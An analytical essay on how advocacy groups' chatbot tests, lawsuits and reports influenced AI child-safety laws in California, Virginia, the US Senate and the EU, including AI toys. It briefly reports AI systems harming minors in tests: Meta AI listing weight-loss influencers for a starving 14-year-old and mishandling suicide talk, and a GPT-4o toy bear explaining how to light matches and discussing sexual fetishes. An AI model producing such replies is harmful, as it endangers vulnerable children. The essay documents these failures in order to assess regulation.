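The timing suggests that the scandal helped bring about the ban, but not that any one report did. AI Forensics had not recommended such a ban in its January brief. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the negotiations, as saying that nudifier apps humiliate real people, "overwhelmingly women". Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones against X.

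### California's two chatbot bills

California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. On 13 October, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, and vetoed the other, AB 1064.

SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If a company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or urging them to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue.

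Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, months before CCDH published *Fake Friend* and ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative published their test of Character.AI, so those tests can't have prompted it. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI over her son's death three months before Padilla introduced the bill, and she campaigned for it. The bill's suicide procedure follows much more directly from her case than from any test. The tests may have helped the bill pass its final votes in September, but so may the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed in late August.

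Common Sense Media's influence on AB 1064 is much clearer, because it sponsored the bill. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of, for example, encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. Newsom wrote that restrictions this broad might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using such products.

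AB 1064, which owed more to a testing group, failed, while the bill that owed more to a bereaved mother became law. This doesn't show that families are generally more persuasive, because there were only two bills and AB 1064 was much stricter. Common Sense Media got some of what it wanted a year later, when SB 1119 included much of the ballot measure it had negotiated with OpenAI.

### The Senate hearing and the GUARD Act

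On 16 September 2025 a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on harm from chatbots. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, the witnesses were three parents, a representative of the American Psychological Association, and Robbie Torney, who ran Common Sense Media's AI programmes.

Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, reported the survey finding that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and described tests of Meta AI on accounts set up as teenagers'. When the testers' messages clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm, Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations. In another test, a tester posing as a 14-year-old described a month of near-starvation and asked for weight-loss influencers to follow, and Meta AI listed ten. Torney said The Washington Post had reviewed the tests and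 independently corroborated many of the results, which makes them more credible than an advocacy group's word alone.

Hearing records also contain material that nobody questioned at the hearing. *Addendum to Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), from the Senate Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, includes a written statement by the campaigner Dawn Hawkins that cites lawsuits, academic studies and Reuters' report on Meta's chatbot rules. Several web links in the statement's footnotes carry a tag for traffic from ChatGPT, so Hawkins or a colleague probably used the chatbot to find those sources. The sources may be sound, but a report can appear in a hearing record without any senator or aide having checked it.

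Hawley introduced the GUARD Act about six weeks later. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026.

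Two details suggest that Common Sense Media influenced the bill. When Hawley introduced it, he said that more than 70% of American children were using these products. He almost certainly took this from Common Sense Media's figure of 72%, which covered only 13- to 17-year-olds and included anyone who had tried an AI companion once. The ban also resembles the group's petition asking Meta to disable AI companions for everyone under 18, which Torney had told the senators about. Hawley could have chosen a milder rule, such as parental consent, so the resemblance is some evidence of the group's influence, but parents and other campaigners were also pressing for strong measures.

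Hawley told the committee that the bill responded to cases of children whom chatbots had groomed and driven to suicide, and he shared accounts from their relatives, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Some of the families watched the vote. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reported that their stories had "fueled" the vote, despite what Hawley called a last-minute lobbying campaign by the industry. The research probably affected how Hawley described the size of the problem more than whether he acted.

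A bill that clears committee is still far from becoming law. The House passed a different package on children's online safety in June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, partly about chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation as part of the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

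### Virginia's legislative report

Virginia's legislature considered two chatbot bills in 2026 and sent both to its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study. The resulting report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), cites its evidence step by step, which makes it unusually useful for tracing influence.

JCOTS counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states that year. The number that became law is less clear, because JCOTS says in one place that 16 bills were signed into law and in others that 16 states passed chatbot legislation. Both can be true only if no state passed more than one bill.

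The JCOTS report uses Common Sense Media's work to support two points. One is that many teenagers use AI companions, for which it cites the 72% survey. Shortly before that, it cites a Pew survey in which only 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind. Companions are chatbots, so their users can't outnumber chatbot users overall. The 72% figure is probably higher because Common Sense Media counted even a single use and defined companions broadly.

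JCOTS also used Common Sense Media's ratings to argue that voluntary safeguards aren't enough. It described the protections at OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Character.AI, then noted that all their chatbots were still rated "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". This supports its conclusion that Virginia should legislate. Citing the tests behind the ratings would have been better, because Common Sense Media decides for itself what counts as high risk.

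Most of the JCOTS report's evidence of harm comes from academic studies, news reports and lawsuits. For instance, it cites a study in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to teenagers' mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. It also cites The New York Times, which had documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots.

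Federal policy may explain why so many states concentrated on children. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for this reason. Someone who compared the new laws with child-safety groups' reports without knowing this could easily give the groups too much credit.

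HB 635, one of the bills that JCOTS studied, shows the clearest trace of advocacy. It would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were capable of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use, eating disorders or illegal activity. The ban would also have covered chatbots capable of offering unsupervised therapy, engaging in sexually explicit interactions or prioritizing "mirroring" the user over safety. AB 1064, Common Sense Media's vetoed California bill, had nearly the same list. Two drafters are unlikely to have written it independently, so the California bill probably served as a model for Virginia's.

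Common Sense Media's wording got into a Virginia bill, but the legislature's own researchers at JCOTS recommended a different approach. They advised legislators to reintroduce chatbot legislation, but to have it protect users of all ages from the most extreme harms and regulate design features instead of content. These features include chatbots' tendency to agree with everything and tactics that keep users talking.

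### AI toys

Tests of AI toys had a more direct effect. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund published results for several toys with built-in chatbots in its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland*. The worst was Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches and explained how to light a match. In longer conversations it discussed sexual fetishes in detail, although the testers had raised the subject of sex first.

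Within days, FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and announced a safety review, and OpenAI confirmed it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules. OpenAI's response is much better evidence of influence than timing alone, because the company was responding to this specific product and gave its reason. The effect was partly temporary, as FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, saying it had strengthened the safeguards. According to news reports, it was again offering OpenAI models.

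In December, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to FoloToy and other toy companies to ask about their safeguards. In January 2026 Padilla, who wrote SB 243, introduced SB 867, which proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots in California. The evidence that PIRG influenced this bill is stronger than the evidence that CCDH influenced SB 243. PIRG's test came before the bill and covered the same kind of product, and there was no widely reported death or major lawsuit over an AI toy to explain the bill. But Padilla was already working on chatbots and children, and the toymaker Mattel had announced a partnership with OpenAI the previous summer, so he might have turned to toys anyway.

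A temporary ban is a large step after tests of a few toys. It makes some sense because young children can't judge a toy's advice and parents can choose other toys. The tests are less useful for deciding whether the ban should last four years or one, or whether it should cover toys that passed.

### The charge of hasty lawmaking

Critics argue that vivid tests lead to hasty and overbroad rules. A transcript of a chatbot helping a child plan a suicide is hard for politicians to ignore, even if such replies are very rare. The tests also leave out people who benefit from the product. In Common Sense Media's own survey, for example, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had practised social skills with them and then applied those skills in real life. Civil liberties groups have objected to the GUARD Act's broad language, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill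 that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill would also require chatbots to check every user's age, which would reduce adults' privacy.

AB 1064's phrase "not foreseeably capable" illustrates the problem. Once someone publishes one harmful reply, the company can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. Read literally, the bill would have kept almost every companion chatbot from children, however rarely it failed. Even Claude, the safest chatbot in CCDH's *Killer Apps* test, did not discourage the would-be attacker in about a quarter of its responses. A court might have read "foreseeably" more narrowly, but companies would have had to guess, and some would have shut out all minors to be safe. Newsom's objection was good, though the industry had its own reasons for making it.

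JCOTS argues that waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to harm, and it compares chatbots with social media. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health, partly because companies hold the data that could settle the question. If legislators wait for proof, the companies can delay regulation by withholding that data. According to evidence given to the British government, which JCOTS also cites, documented harm to individuals has historically been enough to change the rules for other unsafe products.

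This is a strong argument for low-burden measures against severe harms, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis line when someone talks about suicide. Such measures have little downside even if the problem turns out to be rare. It is a much weaker argument for a ban, because an unnecessary ban takes away a product that may never have harmed most of its users.

AB 1064's main fault was its wording rather than its speed. The EU wrote a narrower rule less than a year after the Grok scandal. Its new ban covers systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, it also covers other systems if such outputs are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. One bad output would not be enough to break this rule. Investigators would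 have to show that they could reproduce the result and that the safeguards were inadequate, and repeated tests can help them do this. Companies will certainly argue about what "reasonable" means, and the ban is too new to know how well it works.

Legislators can also use a law to collect the evidence they lack. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Virginia's HB 635 would have gone further by making companies publish their safety test findings and an anonymised catalogue of incidents.
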